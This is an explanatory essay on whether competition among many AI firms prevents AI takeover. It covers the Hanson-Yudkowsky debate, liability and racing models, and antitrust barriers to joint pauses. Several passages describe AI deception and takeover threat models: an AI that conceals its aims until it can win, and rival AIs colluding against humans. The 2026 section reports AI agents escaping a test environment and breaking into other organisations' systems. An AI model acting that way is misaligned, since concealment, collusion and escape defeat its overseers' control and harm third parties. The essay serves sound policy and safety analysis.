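# Competition among many AI systems and firms as a check on AI takeover

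## The claim that competition prevents AI domination

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of work, and researchers have argued for about two decades over whether such systems could take control of human society. Many economists argue that competition would prevent this. They expect rival organisations to build, own and use a great many advanced AI systems. If one system tried to seize power, they argue, all the others would resist it, as would existing courts, police and armies. The attempt would therefore fail, or the system would be deterred from making it.

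The claim is persuasive mainly because of how ordinary business works. The largest companies employ more people than live in Iceland, yet no company rules the economy. A supermarket chain that overcharges loses shoppers to its competitors. Suppliers it cheats can sue, a competition authority can block its mergers, and the state would send a larger force against any private army its directors raised. These checks don't depend on the directors being good people, which makes the idea attractive for AI. If rivals and laws can restrain AI systems too, society can tolerate a fair number of systems with bad aims, much as it tolerates dishonest managers.

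Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, gave the strongest version of this argument in a Quillette essay, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023). He expects a future that "looks like lawful capitalism", in which law and competition push many suppliers to make their AIs civil and useful, and "the best AIs in each area have many similarly able competitors". He wrote that the worst AI failures in such a world would resemble a military coup or a manager stealing from a firm's owners, and usually would not threaten everyone else. The economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted the argument in *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk* and called it "common sense throughout!"

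### The vocabulary

An AI takeover happens when one or more AI systems gain lasting control over human society against the will of humans. Domination is lasting control that no one else can reverse, held by a single actor, which may be an AI, a firm, a state or a coalition. Either can occur without the other, so competition might prevent domination without preventing a takeover. A general who used obedient AI systems to set up a permanent dictatorship would dominate without any AI takeover. If thousands of AIs pushed humans out of every position of influence while still competing among themselves, they would have taken over, although none of them would dominate.

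Two of the standard terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making body at the top, such as an AI or a world government. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. In a multipolar world, several actors have comparable power and none controls the rest, as with the great powers today.

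A misaligned AI has goals that differ from what its developers and users intend. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AIs doing AI research. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. Salamon and Muehlhauser's *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2* describes the explosion as a chain of events that leads "fairly rapidly" from human-level AI to systems far more capable than all of biological humanity.

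### Workers or agents

People who take the economic view treat AIs as workers, machines or firms inside a market and legal order, and expect change to come gradually and in many places at once. Hanson describes AIs as "comparable to both laborers and machines". He argues that economics can apply to such unfamiliar minds because most of its theory describes the abstract players of game theory, who always make the best possible move, so the theory should still hold for cleverer players. He adds that large organisations already do mental work far beyond any individual, and people mostly keep them in check. He also assumes that makers and customers roughly choose an AI's values. Readers on the forum LessWrong, who discussed the essay under *What are reasonable AI fears*, focused on that assumption. One thought current methods wholly incapable of giving AIs chosen values, and another replied that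 ChatGPT's behaviour after training shows developers already doing so.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the best-known exponent of the agent-theoretic view. He treats advanced AIs as agents that pursue goals, and asks what such agents could and would do once they were strong enough. In 2016 he listed four statements and asked Bryan Caplan, also an economist at George Mason, which of them he denied:

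1. Intelligence can serve any goal, so AIs are not automatically nice.
2. An AI with almost any goal gains from acquiring resources, improving itself, and hiding its intentions until it is nearly certain of winning. Yudkowsky's stock example is a machine that wants only to make paperclips and has a use for the atoms in human bodies.
3. AIs may gain ability very quickly, or end up far apart in ability.
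4. Taken together, these make unfriendly AI a critical problem.

Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice and fully accepted the statement about resources and concealment. He rejected the statement about speed and large gaps, and therefore the conclusion.

Concealment matters for the economic view because, if an AI benefits from hiding its aims, its good conduct in the market is weak evidence of what they are. Hostile and friendly systems would both behave well for as long as others could punish them. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a March 2023 reply from Yudkowsky's camp, went further and argued that a superintelligent AI could create its own productive economy from scratch, whatever the human one looked like. Hanson objected in the comments that a single dominant AI exists only after one system has outgrown all the others, so its brilliance can't explain why its owners missed its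 early growth. The objection is fair, but another commenter answered that no brilliance was needed, because developers then had no good measure of dangerous abilities and nothing that would halt a training run when a model acquired them.

### The 2008 exchange

The dispute took its present shape in late 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky argued for several weeks on the blog Overcoming Bias. MIRI later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI's sudden leap in ability through self-improvement.

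Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which owns a set of tools that each help to improve the others. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better ones, and in 1968 showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights, however good, are not enough for a small group to overtake everyone else.

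Yudkowsky took his precedents, the first self-copying molecule and the human brain, from the history of life. By copying itself with occasional errors, the molecule in effect carried out a search for better copies when no other search was happening in the universe, and everything now alive descends from it. He thought these cases differed from Engelbart's team in how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input and in how much advantage each win gives in the next round.

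Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected upheaval. Hanson thought it would most likely come through emulations, which are computer copies of human brains, and he thought past trends suggested that the world economy would take several years to shift to growing a hundred or a thousand times faster. Yudkowsky predicted a jump within "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", in a definition quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. After that jump, one AI could quickly make advances that would take humans decades. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded system would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10%. He called their main disagreement "locality", meaning whether the growth happens inside one project or across a whole economy.

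Hanson listed factors that widen or narrow the gap between the winner and losers of a technological race. The gap widens when quality depends on a few crucial choices, when early wins help with later ones, and when the first to reach a resource can easily seize and defend it. It narrows when information leaks, when competitors share standards, and when firms need inputs from one another. Yudkowsky accepted every item and added some of his own, so they disagreed mainly about which factors would matter most in AI.

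*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* is a later attempt to score the forecasts each man made in the debate. Yudkowsky did better on two: AI has arrived well before brain emulation, and Cyc, a hand-built database of facts that Hanson thought promising, achieved little. Hanson did better on the questions closest to locality, since AI designs converged, improvements in one project spread to others, and computing power mattered far more than Yudkowsky had expected. Overall, the post rates Hanson slightly ahead. But these forecasts were about AI developed by humans, so a good record on them is weaker evidence about a period in which AIs do most of the research.

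### Four conditions

For competition to prevent both domination and AI takeover, four things have to be true:

1. No actor pulls far ahead of the rest.
2. The others can resist an actor that leads.
3. Rival AIs do not combine.
4. The balance that results protects humans, and not only AIs.

If one developer's AI went through an intelligence explosion and no other AI did, the developer's rivals would still be in business but could no longer check its power. *Could a company overpower nations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a company whose AI outclasses every public institution and every other AI, so that people would have to rely on the company's own model, Claude, to protect them from Claude. This scenario doesn't require a misaligned AI, because the model could be perfectly loyal to a chief executive.

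A modest lead may also be enough for domination. If attacking takes far fewer resources than defending, even five equally matched powers are unstable, because whoever strikes first wins. By contrast, *A Dark Forest of ASIs* (artificial superintelligences) compares rival AIs to nuclear states and argues that an AI seeking domination would hold back because it would expect the others to oppose and perhaps destroy it. This deterrence works only if the others notice in time and can still hit back after an attack.

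Yudkowsky expects advanced AIs to settle their differences by agreement, with each getting at least as much as it could have won by fighting. In the ideal version, they read each other's code and adopt a single shared goal, so humans would face competitors acting as one. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) expresses doubt that this will happen quite so neatly. Hanson grants that a coalition of AIs and their allies could seize everyone else's property, but he thinks such seizures are rare because they are hard to organise and because those who start one have reason to fear becoming the targets of the next.

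Even a lasting balance of power among AIs may not protect humans. For much of the nineteenth century, the balance of power in Europe kept the great powers from conquering one another, but it did not protect the peoples they colonised. Hanson addressed this concern for emulations in 2008, arguing that they would leave humans alone mainly because exterminating them would threaten the institutions that kept peace among the emulations. Having many AIs does not determine whether they would need institutions that include humans.

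If any one of the four conditions fails, this form of the claim fails. The outcome might still be good, for example if the AI that pulls ahead has excellent values, but competition would not be what protected people. A failed condition also doesn't guarantee a takeover, since some AI or person must still want control and pursue it. Someone who gave each condition a 90% chance and treated them as independent would put the chance that all four hold at only about 66%. They are probably not independent, though. Easy copying between developers keeps them close in capability, but it also produces similar AIs, which might find it easier to join forces.

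### Who holds the claim and who doubts it

Hanson is confident about the first three conditions and accepts the fourth in a limited sense. He expects humans who own property to live comfortably, but says AIs might gradually come to own more and humans "might no longer be at the center of running our civilization". His claim is more about survival and property than control. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, predicts more bluntly that AI will make humans economically obsolete, and that AIs and people who upgrade their own minds will hold most of the wealth and political influence. He expects this to happen peacefully, with trade continuing and the legal system changing greatly to include the newcomers.

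Caplan's agreement with Hanson is conditional. He wrote on Econlib (2013) that if superintelligence came, it would come in a "gradual and decentralized" manner, but he was sceptical that it would come at all: "I'll believe it when I see it". Three years later he said he would be grateful for self-driving cars within ten years. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, so his doubts about the pace of AI deserve little weight, but his point about decentralisation does not depend on them. The dangerous AIs he expects are ones that governments build to be dangerous.

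Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, wants many AIs in many hands. In a November 2026 interview, *Plural AI* (Naam 2026), he calls concentration of power "the greatest risk" and says he would like everyone in the field to use one another's AIs to check one another's AIs. He is recommending a world of many competitors, whereas Hanson forecasts one. Naam says he would change his mind if there were evidence that a single AI model could by itself pose a material risk of extinction.

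The doubters do not all reject the same condition. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, expect one system to leap ahead, and think that several equal ones would make a deal at humanity's expense. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the first project to succeed might gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that a multipolar world could also turn out badly for people. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the A.I. Futures Project, expects the danger soon. His group's report *AI 2027*, as summarized in the blog post *AI fears and hopes* (2025), is about an autonomous general AI that could emerge within a few years and exert significant control over real events. Doubting the claim does not require expecting foom. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, expects fairly gradual progress with many systems, much as Hanson does, and still thinks that humans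 could lose control as they hand over more decisions.

Economists are divided. Daron Acemoglu of MIT has spent years warning about the power of a few large technology companies, and worries much less about AI systems escaping their developers' control. For economists who share his view, the first condition could fail through ordinary business, as the firm with the most chips, data and customers buys or outlasts its rivals. Governments would have to enforce the competition that Hanson expects the market to supply.

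## How competition is supposed to keep AI firms in line

Hanson's case for competition begins with the reasons companies mostly sell products that work. He applied them to AI twice in 2023, first in a blog post, *AI risk, again* (Hanson 2023), and six weeks later in the Quillette essay. Many organisations supply AIs, so a customer who dislikes one can buy another. A firm whose AI does damage has to pay for it and is also embarrassed. Testing costs less than that, so firms test and monitor their AIs in detail. Customers do the same, because they also lose when an AI misbehaves.

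### From a faulty product to a lawsuit

Competition is supposed to correct faults in AI products even if nobody involved cares about AI safety or the customers who are harmed. Suppose a company sells an AI bookkeeper that sometimes pays the same invoice twice. A shop notices the missing money at the end of the month and complains. Other customers find the same fault, and some of them switch to a rival's product. The company sees the cancellations in its sales figures, traces the error and adds double payments to the tests it runs before each release. One customer runs short of cash, misses its payroll and sues. Competitors hear of the case and check their own products.

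Hanson admits exceptions, such as firms that cheat customers in ways the customers can't see or that harm everyone slightly, as polluters do, but he considers them rare. Where an AI's failures might hurt outsiders more than the firm that made it, he would extend liability law to cover that harm and perhaps require firms to carry insurance. Advertisers have long been better at persuasion than any individual is at resisting it, but he argues that people are protected because they hear many competing persuaders and trust other teams to tell them whom to believe. He expects competition to supply rival AIs that people could use as advisers in the same way.

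Competition does not reliably correct even harmless faults. In the discussion under *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, one commenter argued that a firm losing many customers would quickly notice and investigate. Another, who had written a good deal of software, replied that companies rarely know which fault lost them which sale, that switching is often expensive, and that buyers seldom have more than a few comparable products to choose from. Software companies catch faults in their payment and sign-up pages because they watch those closely, but they miss many elsewhere. On this account, the market corrects the faults that show up in revenue but misses others that matter.

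### An AI that behaves well until it can win

A market could easily deal with the bookkeeper's fault because the victim could see the harm and could leave or sue. The damage was also small enough that everyone survived to learn from it. If an AI hides its aims until it is nearly certain of winning, as Yudkowsky expects, none of these conditions hold.

A second bookkeeper might want control of the money and understand that its owners would replace it if they found out, so it would keep excellent books. Customers would recommend it, the company's revenue would rise, and it would drive out honest but less capable competitors. The programmer in the *Contra Hanson* discussion had this kind of system in mind when he said he did not expect a misaligned superintelligence to reduce company revenue before its takeover attempt succeeded.

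Hanson answers that people deceive too, and that both people and AIs should be tested under unfamiliar conditions designed to catch a liar and supervised more closely whenever circumstances change fast. This should catch an AI that cannot tell a test from a real opportunity. But a company can't give an AI real control of a bank or a power grid to see what it does. The company can safely offer only small or fake opportunities, which a patient AI would turn down.

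Liability is a weak deterrent against the largest harms. A takeover would harm everyone, including people who never bought the product, and might leave no court for them to sue in. Liability also falls short for disasters much smaller than a takeover. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the case of an AI that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so the company would have no financial reason to guard against an even higher toll. A firm worth $100 billion can lose at most $100 billion, whether it does $200 billion of damage or $20 trillion.

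Whether small harms come before a large one depends on the AI. A clumsy or impatient system would try something early and fail, and its owners would learn from the attempt, but a system that is good at waiting would give them no early failure to learn from. Hanson's strongest reply is about how likely such a system is.

### Hanson's unlikely traits

Hanson thinks the AI his critics fear would have to be strange in many ways at once. His later post *Foom Liability* breaks the scenario into parts. Someone sets an AI to improving itself, and it finds a huge, secret improvement that works across a very wide range of tasks and keeps producing rapid gains long after most inventions would have run out. The AI somehow becomes an agent with broad aims, and its values change radically as it grows. Its owners notice nothing, or do nothing, until it can hide its plans or fight them off. Hanson says experience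 offers little support for this combination. The three largest jumps in history, to humans, farming and industry, each lifted large parts of the existing world together, and one tiny part never exterminated the rest. He expects the next jump to take about a decade, which he thinks is plenty of time for ordinary testing to find problems.

Hanson's argument multiplies together the probabilities of several unlikely conditions, which is valid only if the conditions are independent and all necessary. Some are less unlikely than they were in 2023, since AI companies now sell agents as ordinary products. Several are also necessary only for a sudden takeover. A misaligned AI that thousands of firms had installed could wait for years and would not need a secret breakthrough. It would need hidden aims, enough competence to conceal them, and owners who failed to look hard enough, which are much weaker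 requirements than Hanson's full list.

The estimate of a decade is also shaky. A commenter on a LessWrong discussion of Hanson's post, *While I've written on this many times before*, pointed out that an estimate from three past transitions should have a very wide margin of error. Hanson also doubts that one AI could manage its own enormous internal coordination problems, since large firms struggle to manage theirs. Another commenter in that discussion replied that training adjusts every part of a neural network towards a single objective, and that Microsoft would be far more powerful if its chief executive could do this to his employees' brains.

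*Foom Liability* does more for Hanson's position than the list does, because it offers a way to make firms fear the disaster they could never pay for. For every AI that succeeds in a takeover, he reasons, there should be many that come close and fail. A firm that paid heavily for near misses would work to avoid them, and in doing so would also avoid the worst case. He would apply strict liability, the rule for dynamite and pet tigers, under which the owner pays for damage however careful he was. He would also require insurance and set the damages by a formula:

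D = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm the victims suffered. M, which is above zero, and F, which is above one, are numbers that lawmakers would choose. N counts how many of eight warning signs helped to cause the harm:

- the AI was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it worked across a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people on purpose
- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values had changed greatly
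- it fought its owner for control of itself
- it stole other people's property

Suppose M is $1 million, F is 2, and an AI does $9 million of damage. With no warning signs, the owner owes $10 million. If the AI was an agent, it deceived people, and its owner neglected to watch it, those three signs raise the bill to $80 million. All eight signs raise it to $2.56 billion. Yudkowsky, who rarely praises Hanson's ideas, said he could see such a regime "actually helping" if governments enforced it worldwide. A reply on LessWrong, also titled *Foom Liability*, suggested that the most ambitious AI companies should have to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage.

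The proposal still depends on near misses happening and being discovered, so a firm would face no bill for an AI that tries nothing until it can win.

### A model of racing

The objection that people who work on AI policy find most persuasive is that competition rewards haste. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, grants that companies may have some profit motive to make AI safe, if customers demand it or the companies fear regulation, but argues that a fierce race distorts this incentive. Each company would prefer that all of them took more care, but gains by taking less care itself.

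*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this. Teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a fixed maximum, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

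Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The paper then solves for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team could gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety s by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. But with n teams, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut only adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss are equal when s × e/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(e × n), or full safety if that exceeds 1. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams choose full safety and the risk is zero, while five teams choose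 0.4 and the risk is 60%. When there are more teams, each is less likely to have won without the cut, so it has less to lose by cutting safety.

If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risk. With two teams at full enmity, for example, a team with capability below 2 sets its safety at half its capability. If all capabilities are public, the leading team always wins, and its safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity (a level of 1), a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster, because any more caution would tempt the second team to overtake it.

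For μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More rivals usually mean more danger, which weakens the case for relying on many AI companies as a protection. More teams can lower the risk, however, when capability matters far more than haste (μ = 10) and teams know only their own strength. Under full enmity, going from two teams to five then lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams gamble and the best of five teams is rarely weak. If capabilities are public at the same μ, adding those three teams raises the risk from about 10% to 22%. The paper recommends reducing enmity and encouraging teams to merge.

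The teams in the model cut corners even though they all regard a disaster as the worst possible outcome, so greed doesn't explain these results. But the model has no customers, no courts and no reward for coming second. It assumes that the first AI will be so powerful that only the winner matters, which amounts to assuming that one actor pulls far ahead. Hanson describes a market with many products and no end point, where a firm that ships a month late loses only a month of sales.

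A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* raised a different doubt, that teams may need some safety for their AI to work at all. This is plausible, since nobody will pay for an agent that ignores instructions. But that safety would cover the same faults that Hanson's customers would catch and miss the ones that don't show up in use.

### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped a pledge to stop training once its AI reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. It said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors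 are blazing ahead", as quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. The new policy is close to what the racing model predicts when capabilities are public, which is that the leader is as careful as its lead allows.

Asharq Al-Awsat's *Anthropic Calls for Pause of Global AI Development* reported that in June Anthropic suggested a worldwide pause but warned that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead. The next month, people at the leading AI companies signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Both statements come from interested parties, and a company that wants to keep going has reason to blame its rivals. Still, if customers and courts already punished haste, executives would not need to explain that being cautious makes them fall behind.

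Hanson's mechanism is supposed to work through learning from small failures, and one such failure occurred in July. About 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Anthropic disclosed the same month that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations. OpenAI paused part of its training, slowed other development and stopped work on its next model, Astra, for a time. Anthropic also paused some of its training (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In late September OpenAI paused training of its latest models again, according to the Associated Press. Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope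 in internal tests.

Much of this fits Hanson's view. The harm was limited, the companies found out about it, and both gave up valuable time without waiting for their rivals to do the same. Shelving a finished AI model is expensive, and a strict reading of the racing model would not predict it, since a firm that stops alone helps the firm behind it.

The pauses were also partial and mostly short. OpenAI's August pause in training lasted two weeks, and the company began releasing Astra on 3 September. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* accused the leading companies of claiming to support a slowdown while continuing to train and release models. The failures also happened during testing, which Hanson expects to protect everyone else. Unlike an ordinary product test, an AI test can lead to a break-in at another company.

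It is harder to find evidence that the fear of losing customers or being sued influenced the firms. Public accounts of the pauses focus on escaped agents and weak safeguards, with little about lost sales or claims for damages, although executives may well have had both in mind. The customers who went to court that autumn were complaining about the slowdown. Embarrassment, which Hanson also counts on, probably had more influence on the firms.

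On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for companies to slow down until safety research could catch up. He argued that AI was speeding up the development of the next AI, and that the July incident had shown existing safeguards were insufficient. As a first step, he proposed placing independent evaluators inside the companies, with access much like an employee's. He also asked for an antitrust waiver so that the companies could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours.

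Market leaders rarely agree within a day that they should all slow down. The obvious explanation is that each firm wanted to slow down but didn't want to do it alone, as the racing model would suggest. A less flattering explanation is that a slower race benefits whichever firm is ahead.

### Antitrust law and agreements to slow down

In the economic view, competition law helps restrain companies, but it may also stop AI firms from restraining themselves. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds without hearing the justification. The standard example is an agreement to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a joint pause is in form an agreement between competitors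 to stop developing and releasing products.

Safety may not be a valid defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mainly on people outside the market. But a company's lawyers would have to weigh that possibility against the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

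The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead compares three versions of a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities:

- Each company decides for itself, under public pressure. There is no agreement, so there is little legal risk. Anthropic says a pause by one company would only change who is in front.
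- The companies sign an agreement to pause together. This is the most dangerous legally, because they are promising one another to restrict supply.
- Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

Companies will not pause unless they can verify that the others have paused, and they need penalties for cheating. The commitments, inspections and penalties that would make a pause work would also help a plaintiff prove that the competitors had made an illegal agreement.

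Within days of Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company), alleging an unlawful agreement to slow down that would make paid subscriptions worth less. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the plaintiffs accept that AI development needs to slow for safety, but call the plan a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own accountability with collective restraint. This is close to Hanson's position. Their argument would be more convincing if individual accountability were visibly slowing any company down. The allegation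 is unproven, and publicly welcoming an essay may not amount to an agreement.

Companies can cooperate on safety in many ways without a joint pause. They can test one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a 2025 pilot, or report accidents to each other. Holland & Knight warn that existing legal protections, including a statute on joint research, only partly cover such arrangements. In the racing model, sharing safety methods is harmless, but inspections that reveal how close the second-place company is could make the leader less careful, unless the companies also have an agreement that they keep.

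The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it a "ruse" on 7 October. The suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement among the leaders to pause would also protect them from one another, and could protect them from newcomers if it came with rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Felstead wants safety cooperation to be legal but also opposes a general exemption. He would prefer official guidance on which arrangements are allowed or, better still, a statute that requires every developer to stop at specified thresholds. Companies would not be conspiring by obeying such a law, and no American company would lose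 ground to another by stopping.

An American company that slows down might lose ground to a Chinese one. In his essay, Amodei wrote of slowing China's progress and widening the American lead, and the state newspaper China Daily compared his plan to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Anthropic says a credible pause would require leading developers in several countries to stop and to check that the others have stopped. Chinese companies have little reason to join a slowdown whose best-known advocate also wants them to fall further behind.

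## Whether one developer can pull far ahead

How much a company gives up by pausing depends on how far ahead it is and how fast AI is improving. A four-month lead means little when products change every few years, but if products become obsolete within weeks, the same lead could leave competitors with nothing comparable to offer.

### From months to a gap in capability

Suppose capability doubles every D months and a follower is L months behind, so that it has today what the leader had L months ago. The leader has fitted L/D doublings into that time, and its capability is therefore 2^(L/D) times the follower's. With a lag of four months, the ratio depends entirely on the pace:

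| Capability doubles every | Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26 |
| 4 months | 2 |
| 1 month | 16 |

The follower is four months behind in every row.

At recent rates of progress, a rich company can make up for a four-month lag in algorithms by buying more computing power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect estimates of how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result. One estimate is threefold a year and another is tenfold. To match the leader, a company using algorithms four months old would need 1.4 times as much computing power at the threefold rate and 2.2 times as much at the tenfold rate. That is expensive but possible, whereas hardly any company could obtain sixteen times as much.

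Steady doubling is also the mild case, because growth may speed up as capability rises if AIs do AI research. In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to capability C, so dC/dt = kC². The solution is C = 1/(k(T − t)), which becomes infinite at a date T. Real capability can't become infinite, so the formula can describe only the period before T. If the follower is L months behind, then when the leader is R months from T, the follower is R + L months from it, and the leader is 1 + L/R times as capable. With a four-month lag, the leader is 1.33 times as capable a year before T, twice as capable four months before, five times as capable one month before, and 17 times as capable a quarter of a month before.

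If the leader then runs out of chips or ideas and its progress levels off, the follower closes the gap four months later. Such a lead is enormous but brief, and it matters only if the leader uses it to do something others can't undo.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the lag between projects with the length of the takeoff, meaning the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, a follower that is months behind will probably not have started its own takeoff when the leader finishes. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it together. He thought a takeoff lasting months or years could lead to either outcome.

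### Hoarded ideas and shared ones

Most forecasts now fall in Bostrom's middle range. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that even at that speed a single project could get far enough ahead to take over. He started from Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a country 30 years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have conquered the world. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and a single ship of the new type could have beaten all the old ones together. At 10 to 100 times the speed, the equivalent lead is between three years and about four months. He gave at least a 30% chance that one AI project would be able to take over.

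Kokotajlo thought the leader could stay ahead without out-inventing the rest of the world, by using everyone's published discoveries and keeping the largest stock of private ones. He argued that leaks and spying would not become 10 or 100 times faster along with the research, because the people and offices would be much the same. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. The leader might not have to sell its discoveries either, since a parent company could cover its losses, as DeepMind's was then doing at about a billion dollars a year. England had tried and failed to keep its industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo thought a whole economy was much leakier than an AI project.

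He later withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had mistaken a lead in ideas for a lead in time. He compared two companies that share none of their ideas to identical cars accelerating up a ramp. If one enters three seconds ahead, the distance between them grows, but the gap stays at three seconds. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public sources, this acts like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

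Suppose the leader has 140 ideas and the follower has 100 and gains 10 a month, so the leader is four months ahead. Research then speeds up tenfold, and nearly all of it is public. The follower now gains 100 ideas a month, so a lead of 40 ideas amounts to only twelve days. The leader would need 400 private ideas to stay four months ahead. Once both have absorbed 900 public ideas, the leader has 1,040 and the follower has 1,000, and the ratio between them has fallen from 1.4 to 1.04.

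Acceleration therefore widens the gap in capability when companies hoard their discoveries and narrows it when they share most of them. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get far enough ahead. He conceded to a reader that the power to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time. If so, his correction is less reassuring, because the lead in ideas still grows slightly.

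### Many small advances

Hanson doubts that any one company's private discoveries would be important enough to put it far ahead. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's book on the sudden leap that Hanson rejects, in which a small team with tiny resources finds one big innovation in its AI's architecture. Hanson complained on Overcoming Bias that Bostrom's book hardly discussed this "local explosion", although much of its argument assumed one.

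A small team could pull far ahead only if progress were lumpy, with much of the value arriving in a few large advances. Hanson argues on Overcoming Bias that research on innovation finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements, in computer science as in other fields. He adds that exceptions such as nuclear weapons are rare.

The size of the advances matters because luck averages out over many small ones. If two equally good teams make discoveries at random and each averages about 100 small advances a year, they will usually finish the year within 15 of each other. If each instead averages one large advance a year, almost half the time one team will have at least one and the other none.

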